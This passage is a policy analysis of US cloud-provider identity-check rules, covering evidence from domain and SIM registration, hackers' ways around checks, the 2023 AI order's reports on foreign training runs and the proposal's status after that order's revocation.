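| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Registrar confirms an email address or phone number before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Free encryption certificates | 81% fewer |

ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that these are correlations. A free certificate makes a phishing site look more trustworthy, so if it has any effect, it should attract phishers. The last row of the table shows the opposite, probably because registrars that offer free certificates differ in some other way that the model missed. The same could be true of registrars that confirm phone numbers.

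The 63% figure also combines identity checks with other hurdles, such as registration delays. The 70% figure comes from a check that doesn't establish who a customer is, since anyone can pass it with a disposable email address. If the association is causal, much of the benefit may come from slowing automated sign-ups, and a passport check might add less than its supporters expect.

A second model compared the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones and found that restrictions reduced the odds that a domain was malicious by only about 19%. This reduction is smaller than the first model's 63%, possibly because restrictions keep honest customers away too, though the models are too different for a direct comparison. ICANN sees no sign in the results that the restrictions deterred legitimate customers, but Nosyk and colleagues thought the restrictions might do so.

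ICANN also compares Denmark's .dk with China's .cn. Both require identity verification, but .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused endings. The number of .cn domains connected to botnet command servers rose from 106 in the second half of 2025 to 923 in the first half of 2026, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026). Spamhaus could not say whether the cause was one campaign, a change in customers or a change in the registry's vetting. The identity requirement drove spammers out of .cn in 2009, but it has not kept botnet operators out since.

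### SIM registration and crime

Many more countries have tried identity checks on SIM cards, but their effects have been poorly studied. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. According to Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*, Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment concluded that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. This is rare evidence on investigations as well as deterrence. But Statewatch goes too far in concluding that registration has no direct effect on crime, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that.

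Some officials report large benefits from customer registration. Philippine police recorded a 42.9% fall in cybercrime after full SIM registration, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*. In Mozambique, telecom fraud fell 64% in 2025, to 195,045 cases, and the regulator attributed most of the drop to a new registration process (Telecompaper's *Mozambican telecom fraud drops 64% in 2025*). Both figures only compare one period with another, and both come from agencies with a stake in the policy. Fraud could have fallen for other reasons, or moved to apps and foreign numbers.

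Black-market prices offer a less partisan measure. Many websites text a code to verify a new user's phone number, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one and $0.26 with an American one. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules.

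The same data show how much enforcement matters. Russia also requires identification from SIM card buyers, but a Russian verification cost $0.08. Vendors stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, after a new law banned registering accounts for other people. Some vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

Criminals can also pay someone else to register a SIM card. In August 2026, police in Singapore arrested 20 people and investigated 42 others on suspicion of registering SIM cards for illicit purposes (Singapore Police Force's *62 Persons Investigated For Suspected Involvement In Registering Sim Cards* (2026)). The operation took two and a half weeks, according to AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026). In such cases, a registration record can lead police to the person who registered the card, who may not know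 who is using it.

Among honest people, identity checks most hurt those without identity documents. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* points out that undocumented migrants and some of the poorest people can't register SIM cards at all.

### How far the findings apply to servers

The Danish result probably overstates what a server rule could achieve. Every .dk domain has to go through one registry, whichever reseller sells it, and the registry can switch the domain off. No company has that control over the server market. A hacker refused by one provider can try hundreds of others, as MaxiDed's merchants did.

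However, victims are more likely to trust an American server, just as they are more likely to trust a .dk domain. Checks might therefore hinder an espionage team that needs an American address more than they hinder a botnet operator, but the espionage team is also better able to pay for a false identity.

Spam and phishing are much easier to count than espionage because they reach thousands of strangers, who report them, while the SolarWinds intrusion went unnoticed for months. Even a perfect trial of identity checks that counted complaints would therefore reveal little about their effect on spies. Nosyk and colleagues found that quick suspensions barely affected where phishers registered, probably because a phishing site can collect enough passwords in an hour. Spies who need a server for months have more to lose when a provider closes the account.

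There is little information about hosting companies themselves. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN*, a 2024 study of content delivery networks, found that 21 providers required only a working email address from new customers, while six, including Alibaba and Huawei Cloud, verified identity through a bank card.

Alibaba's network still had 588 newly observed botnet command servers in the first half of 2026, and ColoCrossing's had 589. ColoCrossing was one of the two hosts that researchers approached successfully with a false name in 2016. Alibaba's cloud is far larger, so its rate of abuse is presumably much lower, which is consistent with identity checks reducing abuse. But the two companies differ in many other ways, and Alibaba may not apply the same check to every product.

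Spamhaus treats a high number of command servers on a network as a sign that the company running it, or its resellers, verify customers poorly. In separate advice to hosting companies, Spamhaus recommends confirming email addresses and phone numbers, but says that such steps are "not a solution" and can only limit the damage.

A simple count before and after an American rule would not settle the question either, because the number of malicious servers can fall for other reasons. Spamhaus found 21,425 botnet command servers worldwide in the second half of 2025 and 14,952 in the next six months, a fall of 30%. In the United States the number fell by 16%, to 4,244, although no American identity rule took effect in that time.

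### Ways around a check

A hacker can use a stolen identity or pay someone for the use of theirs. In either case the provider may do every check correctly and still record the name of someone who has never rented a server. Even a face comparison doesn't help if the person in the passport photograph is cooperating with the hacker.

People can avoid the sign-up check by buying an account that someone else opened. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026) found virtual private servers on offer in 37 communities on the messaging app Telegram. It also recorded sales of ready-made logins to Windows machines. Monitoring can catch an account that changes hands if the provider looks for it. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that shared hosting companies mostly monitor their systems to keep them running well, and few look for abuse inside customers' websites. A hacker who breaks into an honest customer's account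 at such a company has a good chance of going unnoticed.

Artificial intelligence has made identity documents easier to forge. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using AI tools to alter or create identity documents and get past verification. Some checks make it easy to submit a forged image. In a test of age checks on adult websites, *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found that five of the eight services that accepted documents let users upload an existing image instead of taking a new photograph.

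A forged image fools a provider that only checks whether the picture looks real. It is much less useful against a system like NemID, which requires customers to log in with an identity that the state has already verified. American providers have no such system for customers from most of the world, and they would need it most for the foreigners covered by the 2021 order.

Hackers can avoid the checks most simply by renting servers outside the United States. Almost three-quarters of the botnet command servers that Spamhaus found in early 2026 were already in other countries. Pushing more hackers onto foreign servers might help the NSA, but victims would be no safer unless somebody monitored those servers.

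### Routers that nobody rented

Chinese government hackers have also avoided renting servers by taking over other people's equipment. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a botnet of hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. A group known as Volt Typhoon had used them to hide its attacks on critical infrastructure. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The FBI had deleted the malware from the routers in December 2023 with a court's permission.

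To a water company under attack, the connection would have seemed to come from an ordinary American household, which was itself a victim. The household's internet provider already knew who its customer was, so a passport check would not have identified the attacker.

In a joint advisory the following month, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group often used the victims' own accounts and built-in software, which left little for security programs to detect. It also passed some traffic through virtual private servers. An identity check could have made a difference there only if the hackers had rented the servers rather than broken into them.

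Flax Typhoon worked on a larger scale. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices around the world. It said a Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, had built the botnet and let its customers control the infected devices through an online application. The FBI and its partners had counted over 260,000 devices in the botnet in June 2024, almost half of them in the United States.

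Botnets like these still need servers to send instructions. If an operator rents one from an American company, an identity check applies, and investigators who find the server can ask for the records. But the operator can put the server abroad and still reach victims through American routers. The FBI dealt with both botnets by getting court orders and sending commands to the infected devices. Replacing old routers would have prevented more of the damage than checking customers' identities.

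### What checks might still achieve

Supporters of identity checks can accept all this and still argue that the checks are worthwhile, because most hackers don't work for a skilled intelligence service. Many are criminals who watch their costs closely. ICANN reports that phishers' domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones. An extra dollar or two per account matters to these criminals, and the SIM prices suggest that strict rules can add that much.

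The cost of getting past identity checks also grows with the number of accounts. A spammer who goes through 100 servers a week would need a steady supply of identities, while a spy who keeps one server for six months needs only one, and a government can afford a convincing one. Checks should therefore reduce cheap, high-volume abuse the most, although Trump justified the 2021 order partly by citing espionage.

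Identity checks could plausibly give investigators leads, but this is almost untested. A hacker who uses a stolen passport may have bought it from a seller police already know, and one who pays somebody to open an account leaves a witness. Identity rules can also give providers an easy reason to close accounts, as in Denmark, where the registry could delete a domain for missing papers without proving any crime. However, the Mexican assessment found no benefit to investigators, and no study of hosting has measured how often verified names lead to the right person.

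### A numerical example

Suppose an American provider gets 100,000 foreign sign-ups a year, and 1,000 of them (1%) come from people who intend to abuse the server. An identity check stops 60% of those people, but the provider also loses 3% of its honest customers because they have the wrong documents, fail the check by mistake or give up. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements for servers.

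The provider would stop 600 abusive sign-ups and lose 2,970 honest customers, or about five for each abusive sign-up stopped. This result depends heavily on how common abuse is. Interisle (2026) estimates that criminals bought at least 10% of new domains under generic endings such as .com in 2025. If 10% of server sign-ups were abusive, the provider would stop ten times as many abusive sign-ups and lose slightly fewer honest customers.

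It could also copy Denmark and check only the customers who look risky. Suppose the riskiest tenth of sign-ups includes 70% of the abusers, and the check works as well on them as on everyone else.

| Assumptions | Abusive sign-ups stopped | Honest customers lost | Honest customers lost for each abusive sign-up stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% abusive, check everyone | 600 | 2,970 | 5.0 |
| 10% abusive, check everyone | 6,000 | 2,700 | 0.5 |
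| 1% abusive, check the riskiest tenth | 420 | 279 | 0.7 |

Checking only the riskiest tenth of customers stops 180 fewer abusers than checking everyone but keeps 2,691 more honest customers. This approach depends on the provider being able to spot risk in advance, and hackers would try to look like low-risk customers once they learned what the provider was looking for.

The check prevents less abuse if the abusers it stops rent servers elsewhere. If half of them do, the first policy loses about ten honest customers for each abuser who gives up, or roughly $1,000 at a loss of $100 per honest customer. That would be cheap for preventing a ransomware attack on a hospital but expensive for preventing a weekend of spam. Honest customers can rent elsewhere too, so much of the loss would fall on the American provider, and a foreign competitor would gain some of it.

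## How AI training reports were added to the cloud identity rule, 2023 to 2024

President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence on 30 October 2023, while the White House was still reviewing the Commerce Department's draft rule on identity checks. Section 4.2(c) of the order required Commerce to propose that American cloud providers report foreign customers who used their servers to train very large AI models. Section 4.2(d) required it to propose that providers make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Commerce added both duties to the draft rule.

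An AI model starts as a collection of random numbers. During training, software adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model can accurately predict an enormous amount of text or other data. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Many developers rent the chips from cloud providers, which may be among the few outsiders who know that a large training run is under way.

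### The argument for checking who rents AI chips

In the same month, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed identity checks for anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading model. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, was partly a response to concerns about China. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim also feared that future models might help amateurs design biological weapons, automate hacking or cause harm in ways nobody had predicted. The paper barely discusses hackers who rent servers to disguise their location.

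Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to a ban on Chinese customers. The United States can't take back a chip after a company exports it, but a provider can switch off a rented one at any time. They thought a ban would cost American companies sales while China developed its own supply or found another.

The scheme relies on information that providers already have. A provider bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate how many calculations a customer has run by multiplying the hours by the chip's speed. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of a government threshold, and would have to cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks. Customers would supply incorporation papers, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of purpose. The provider would report to the government only customers who matched a "high-risk"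 profile, for example because their funding was unclear.

They suggested starting with a threshold near the amount of computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. In 2023, that threshold would have covered only a handful of models.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. American banks mostly ignored an early duty to report large transactions until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Many customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly try to avoid being reported by dividing a project among several providers. This would be less convenient than splitting a bank deposit, because chips used for training have to exchange data constantly and work best in one large cluster.

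The paper recommended using the 2021 order if possible, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones for those near the threshold. If that order's authority was too narrow, the president could issue a new one. Biden issued a new order within weeks, but there is no public sign that the paper influenced him. Others had already proposed the idea, including Microsoft, which had called for similar checks that May.

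### What Biden told Commerce to propose

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the text of the order and Biden's letter reporting it to Congress. Under section 4.2(c), a provider would tell Commerce who the foreign customer was and that the training run existed, and Commerce could ask for more information. If the customer rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to the American provider, which would pass the report on to Commerce. Providers would have to forbid foreign resellers to sell the providers' servers unless the resellers sent these reports.

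Section 4.2(d) covers any foreign person who gets an account from a foreign reseller, even for one cheap virtual server, regardless of the size of any AI model involved. In the earlier example of a Singapore company that resells Virginia servers to a customer in Jakarta, the 2021 order left it unclear whether anyone had to verify the Jakarta customer. Under a rule based on section 4.2(d), the Virginia provider would have to make the Singapore company do it. This was the main way the AI order addressed the original problem of hackers using rented servers.

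Biden copied most of the 2021 order's list of records into section 4.2(d), including payment details and the times and internet addresses of logins. He left out the national identification number, and Commerce later dropped it for American providers' own customers too.

The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose the training reports and 180 days to propose the reseller checks. Commerce filed a proposal covering both on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline.

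### Why the reports had to concern hacking

Biden issued both clauses under IEEPA, using the emergency that Obama had declared over foreign hacking in 2015. Biden told Congress that the clauses would address this emergency and "developments in associated technologies". A president can use IEEPA only against the declared threat, so Biden could not use it to require reports on every dangerous AI model. The reporting clause covers a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

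Biden required reports from American developers under the Defense Production Act, which is not limited to foreign persons or to hacking. Until Commerce chose other limits, section 4.2(b) set the reporting threshold for these developers at 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The clause on foreign customers has no lower threshold for such models. A company in Ohio that used 10^24 calculations to train a biology model would have had to report it, but if a foreign company had trained the same model on rented American chips, the clause's interim threshold would not have required its provider to report it.

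Biden could have tried to declare a separate emergency over foreign AI development. That would have required him to identify an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and would have invited its own legal challenges. Using the existing emergency was easier, but it tied the reports to only one of the dangers that worried Egan and Heim.

The restriction to hacking may have excluded few large models, because a model that writes fluent text and computer code can help with many of a hacker's tasks. The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal listed several of these tasks, including finding software flaws, choosing targets and tricking people into revealing passwords. It also listed spreading disinformation, which is harder to fit into the 2021 order's definition because a false news story does not by itself compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system.

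The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that without narrow technical limits, the definition could include any sufficiently large model. Commerce gave no number in the proposal and planned to publish the limits later in interpretive rules, which agencies can generally issue without asking for public comment.

The concern about hacking was partly a forecast in 2023. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help. The models' safeguards were off in these tests, and nobody was defending the network.

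### The interim threshold

Until Commerce set its own limits, the order applied a temporary test to foreign customers' models. A model met the test if it required more than 10^26 calculations and was trained on a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 calculations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in one data center and linked by network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

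At a full speed of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would take 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Clusters never reach full speed in practice, because chips are sometimes idle until data or results from other chips arrive. At 40% of full speed, a plausible figure for a large run, training would take about 29 days.

A leading AI chip of 2023 could do roughly 10^15 calculations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the cluster in the test would contain about 100,000 such chips. The next table shows what happens if a developer uses fewer.

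| Chips | Maximum calculations per second | Time for 10^26 at full speed | Time at 40% of full speed | Large enough for the interim test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 11.6 days | 29 days | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 23 days | 58 days | No |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 116 days | 289 days | No |

On a literal reading of the cluster requirement, a developer could avoid a report by using half as many chips for twice as long, or by splitting the run between two data centers. The test for American developers' models doesn't have this gap, because it depends only on the number of calculations. Biden gave no reason for the cluster requirement, but he may have added it so that providers could recognize a covered customer from what the customer ordered.

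The number of calculations a customer buys is also an imprecise measure of how many went into the final model. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments before and during the main training run, so the total computing they use may be two to four times what goes into the final model. A customer who bought 2 × 10^26 calculations might therefore have trained a model with only 0.5 to 1 × 10^26, and the provider could not tell this from the bill.

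### Old and new parts of the 2024 proposal

Commerce gave its proposal the same title as the 2021 order and collected comments in the docket, or public file, that it had opened that year. The proposed regulation's list of legal authorities included the 2021 order but not the AI order, though the introduction explained both. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's alert for clients, called the combined duties "significant".

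| Part of the proposal | Source | What Commerce did with it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum data on foreign customers | 2021 order | Dropped national identification numbers and added the place where the customer would use the server |
| Beneficial owners, at 25% or with substantial control | New in 2024 | Required providers to identify them and verify the foreign ones |
| Records kept for two years | Record-keeping from 2021, period new in 2024 | Started the two years when the account closed or the customer last used it |
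| Identity programs at foreign resellers | 2023 order | Made the US provider responsible for them |
| Ending a relationship with a failing reseller within 30 days | New in 2024 | Added it as a way to enforce the reseller checks |
| Reports on AI training | 2023 order | Added deadlines and technical details |
| Exemptions for good security | 2021 order, extended to resellers in 2023 | Described the program a company would need |
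| Yearly certification to Commerce | New in 2024 | Required it for providers and each foreign reseller |

The special measures against named countries and persons also came from the 2021 order.

The proposal is inconsistent about which customers must provide the minimum data. Commerce wrote in the introduction that providers would collect it from all prospective customers. The regulation itself requires it only from foreign customers. Providers need only collect enough from others to decide whether they are American, so Americans would have to provide less.

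Under the 2021 order, American resellers would have to verify their own foreign customers, though they could adopt their supplier's identity program. The 2023 order would require foreign resellers to have a program too. Their American suppliers would have to certify it every year and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. Commerce would then have a list of every provider's foreign resellers. In 2024 it had no such list and said it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were.

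Commerce also described the 30-day limit in two ways. According to the introduction, a provider would have to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller's program had failed. The regulation itself gives the reseller a chance to fix the problem, but the provider must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the reseller has not done so, or if continuing would increase the risk of hacking.

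The Warsaw company in the earlier example split 50 machines into 1,000 virtual servers. If the Dallas data center stopped serving it because of one careless sub-reseller, up to 1,000 servers could go offline, including those of honest customers. A reseller that failed to send AI training reports would face a milder penalty at first. The provider would ask it to comply, suspend service if it did not, and restore service once it gave adequate assurances.

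A provider would have to report a training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Foreign resellers would have the same deadline for reporting to the provider, which would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Biden's order required reports to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Commerce also wanted an estimate of the number of calculations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and a description of how the developer protected the finished model from theft. The developer would have to disclose serious security breaches from the previous four years.

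Commerce gave several examples of transactions that providers would have to report. In one, an American cloud provider invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for the provider's own service. It would have to report the transaction if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a covered model. In another, a planned model is too small to report at first but becomes a covered model after the developer changes the training, so the provider would have to watch for such changes after signing the contract.

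Commerce defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. A provider that deliberately ignored the facts would also count as knowing them, so it could not avoid the reporting duty that way.

When a provider applied for an exemption from the identity rules, Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and joined a group that analyzed threat data together, much as NSTAC had recommended. But an exempt provider would still have to report foreign customers' training runs, since the government cannot learn who is training a large model from a provider's protections against ordinary hackers.

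### How many companies the rule would cover

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms. The lower figure covers a core group of providers that sell directly to customers. The upper figure also includes all 1,812 American companies in the census category for telecommunications resellers, though Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud servers.

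The upper figure is not a reliable maximum because it may leave out small hosting companies, even though it includes many telephone resellers that sell no servers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition counted more than 17,000 businesses in the hosting category. Some of those surely fall outside the rule too, but the gap between that count and the upper figure is too large to ignore.

Commerce estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. That averages about $11,000 per firm in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one. A company charging $5 a month per server would need to rent out about 1,560 servers to bring in $93,000 a year, before paying for electricity or staff.

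Commerce estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to check and record one customer's identity. At that rate, 100,000 foreign sign-ups a year would require about 33,000 hours of work, or roughly 17 full-time employees. Commerce also estimated about 20 minutes for a report on a training run, which seems optimistic for a form that covers technical details and four years of security breaches. But few providers would have to file many of these reports.

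Commerce did not have enough data to calculate the rule's benefits. It argued that foreign attacks were increasing and that their cost was "undoubtedly high", but did not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent.

### A cheap server compared with a training run

A foreign customer who rented a virtual server for a week to log in to American companies with stolen passwords would pay about $8, based on MaxiDed's typical price of $35 a month for a server that allowed abuse. A foreign customer renting thousands of chips to train an AI model might spend $50 million, about six million times as much.

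| | Server for a week | Training run on thousands of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to check | Every foreign customer, including those with free trials | A handful of very large ones in 2023 |
| How they usually buy | Online, within minutes | Through sales staff, after reserving chips in advance |
| What the provider can see | Payment details, logins and traffic that may look ordinary | The number and type of chips, how they connect and how long they run |
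| What a verified name adds | A possible lead after an attack | Mainly a way for the government to learn about the project |
| Who escapes the rule | Hackers with stolen identities, hijacked machines or foreign servers | Developers with their own chips, foreign providers or runs below the threshold |

Providers can find a large customer much more easily than a hacker, whose server looks like thousands of others and may be noticed only after a victim complains. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so providers would have few borderline cases to investigate. Chips were also scarce in 2023, and a customer who needed thousands of them could not sign up under a false name and start work ten minutes later.

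This advantage depends on keeping the threshold up to date. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the computing used for training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, a leading run would use eight to 64 times as much after three years, and a fixed threshold would cover many more customers. Biden let Commerce revise the threshold for this reason.

Providers see only part of what even a large customer is doing. Many promise not to look at customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A provider may know that 20,000 chips are busy without knowing whether the customer is training a new model or running a finished one for millions of users. Egan and Heim hoped that the network layout and pattern of use would help distinguish the two, but called for more research.

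It is even harder to know whether a model will be good at hacking before the developer has finished training it. Under the interim test, a provider would count the calculations used in training and report the customer once the total was high enough. The reports would therefore mostly reflect the size of training runs, although the clause's legal basis was hacking.

Learning the customer's name is also more useful in the hacker's case, because investigators often lack it. The company spending $50 million has usually negotiated a contract with its provider, which may also have checked its finances, so the provider probably already knows its name. But the government may not know about the training run.

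An identity check at sign-up is therefore of relatively little use for AI training, although the provider may still need to find out who is behind a shell company. The report to Commerce is more useful because it could reach officials during the training run, and they could then ask the provider for more information. With a hacker's server, the government would normally ask for the customer's name only after something had gone wrong.

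### Was the cloud rule a sensible place for AI reports?

Speed is the strongest practical argument for reusing the rule. Biden did not need a new law from Congress, and he could borrow the 2021 order's definitions of foreign persons, cloud accounts and providers. Commerce already had a draft, a docket and comments from the industry. It proposed the training reports less than three months after Biden's order, while the identity rule had taken three years to reach the same stage.

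Some of the work would also have overlapped for providers. Most of the customer details in a training report are ones they would collect under the identity program, and a foreign reseller would need procedures for both. The reseller checks were also useful for AI, since a developer could otherwise rent chips through a foreign company without the American provider learning who was using them.

But adding AI training reports to the identity rule placed AI duties on many companies that could never have a customer to report. Every provider without an exemption would have to describe in its certification how it detected large training runs. A cheap virtual server might manage 10^11 calculations per second and would take about 32 million years to reach 10^26 calculations. A small hosting company could presumably complete this part of the form in one sentence, but a rule written only for AI training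 would not have required an answer from it. This is why Egan and Heim wanted to limit the thorough checks to large customers.

The legal basis also limited the training reports to foreign customers. The reports would not cover an American company training the same model on the same chips, so Biden had to cover American developers separately. If a foreign developer hired an American company to train a model on its behalf, Commerce's proposal would count this as a foreign transaction, but the provider would have to recognize that its American customer was acting for somebody else.

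Monitoring training runs would miss many hackers, because they can use a model that someone else has trained, either through an online service or by downloading it, without coming near 10^26 calculations themselves. The government could learn from a report that a foreign company was building a powerful model, but not who later used that model to break into a hospital's computers.

Commerce would also have gained no general power to stop a training run, because the order required a report rather than a license. The special measures could bar a foreign person from American servers, but only after a finding about hacking, which does not cover training a model. The reports would not by themselves have enforced export controls, but they would have shown officials which foreign companies were renting large numbers of chips. Egan and Heim had recommended changing the export rules separately so that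 providers would need a license to sell such large amounts of computing to listed foreign companies.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticized combining identity checks with AI reports in a comment on the proposal. They supported identity checks as an important step but thought Commerce had not clearly explained which danger the AI reports were meant to address. They recommended going ahead with the identity checks and delaying the AI reports until American allies agreed to similar ones. They warned that otherwise both honest and malicious developers might move to foreign providers.

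Their criticism of Commerce's explanation is persuasive, because a report on a model that might someday help a hacker serves a different purpose from a record that identifies a hacker after an attack. Their order of priorities is more debatable. Hackers can switch to foreign providers far more easily than a developer who needs thousands of scarce chips in one place, so if the risk of losing customers is a reason to wait for allies, it applies at least as strongly to the identity checks. But a developer may be more reluctant than an ordinary customer to tell a foreign government about its plans, and an American provider could lose tens of millions of dollars when a single developer leaves.

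## What remained after the AI order was revoked, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked dozens of other Biden orders. No cloud provider had to change anything, because Commerce had never finalized its 2024 proposal. But Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to require reports on AI training or identity checks by foreign resellers.

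### What the proposal lost

IEEPA gives its powers to the president, so the Department of Commerce can use them only to the extent that an executive order delegates them. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes the department's 2024 proposal as carrying out specific provisions of two orders. Most of the proposal's sections can therefore be matched to one order or the other.

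| Section of the proposal | Subject | Position after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.302 | Identity programs at US providers | Still rests on section 1 of the 2021 order |
| 7.303 | Identity programs at foreign resellers | Lost its direct basis |
| 7.304 and 7.305 | Reports to Commerce on those programs, and compliance assessments | Still have a basis for providers' own programs, but a doubtful one for resellers' |
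| 7.306 | Exemptions | Still has a basis for providers |
| 7.307 | Special measures | Still rests on section 2 of the 2021 order |
| 7.308 | Reports on AI training | Lost its basis |
| 7.309 and 7.310 | Enforcement and reporting of violations | Useful only for the duties that remain |

The revocation most clearly removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order calls for records of who customers are, how they pay and when they log in, but not of what they compute. Commerce could argue that knowing about a training run helps prevent hacking, but that would stretch an order that never mentions AI.

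The position of foreign resellers is less clear. In the earlier example, a Singapore company resells servers in Virginia to a customer in Jakarta. Whether anyone must verify that customer depends once again on how broadly Commerce reads "sub-lessee" in the 2021 order. Commerce could also attach conditions to a particular reseller's account as a special measure, but not until 180 days after it finalizes the identity rules.

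The direct instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers lasted less than 15 months and never bound any reseller. There is no public sign that Trump considered it separately from the rest of Biden's order, although it applied even to customers who had nothing to do with AI.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of promoting American AI. The training reports were an obvious candidate for that review, unlike the basic identity checks, which came from an earlier Trump order.

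### The emergency behind the 2021 order

The 2021 order depends on the national emergency over foreign hacking, which would have lapsed on 1 April 2026 without a new notice. Trump signed one on 24 March, continuing the emergency for another year. The notice lists both the 2021 order and the 2023 AI order among the steps taken to address the emergency, but marks only the AI order as revoked. This is good evidence that the administration regards the 2021 order as still in force.

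The notice preserves the emergency on which such a rule would depend, but it neither directs Commerce to finish the rule nor sets a new deadline.

The notice also cites two orders from 2025 that changed who can face sanctions for hacking. Biden's Executive Order 14144, signed four days before he left office, widened the grounds for freezing hackers' property under Obama's 2015 order. Trump's Executive Order 14306 of 6 June 2025 limited those sanctions to foreign persons. Neither changed the 2021 order or restored the reseller checks.

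### The status of the 2024 proposed rule

The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment on the proposal (Department of Commerce, 2024). The law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes objections much like those of 2021. Some commenters wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, while others asked it to cover fewer products and providers. Akin Gump still expected a final rule.

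No final rule has followed. No official notice withdrawing or replacing the proposal has come to light either, so the close of comments in April 2024 is the last clear date in its official history. Proposed rules do not expire, and an agency can leave one untouched for years. The rule is most accurately described as unfinished. After more than two and a half years, it is reasonable to guess that it is dormant, but Commerce does not appear to have said so.

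The government's twice-yearly agenda of planned regulations is a poor guide to this rule, as its omission from the spring 2023 edition showed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that issued the proposal, has also been slow to remove another rule it had abandoned. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The bureau's silence about the identity proposal is therefore weak evidence of its plans.

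Commerce could still finalize the surviving parts. Courts generally allow an agency to adopt a narrower rule than it proposed if the public could have anticipated the change. Dropping the AI reports would probably pass that test, because commenters asked for it. But the cost estimates and comments from 2024 concern a combined rule, and the cloud market has changed a lot since then. A cautious department would seek public comment again.

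### The turn to export controls

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American AI chips under the export rules could still rent them in another country, such as Malaysia.

The bureau's own reading of the law had left this route open. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau repeated this in 2014. Letting someone in Beijing use a chip in Kuala Lumpur therefore did not count as an export, although shipping the chip to Beijing would have.

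In January 2026 the bureau tried to restrict remote use through the conditions on individual chip licenses. The text in the Federal Register (2026) required the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The applicant also had to list remote users who were in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered there. These are identity checks on cloud customers, but they apply only to companies seeking a chip license.

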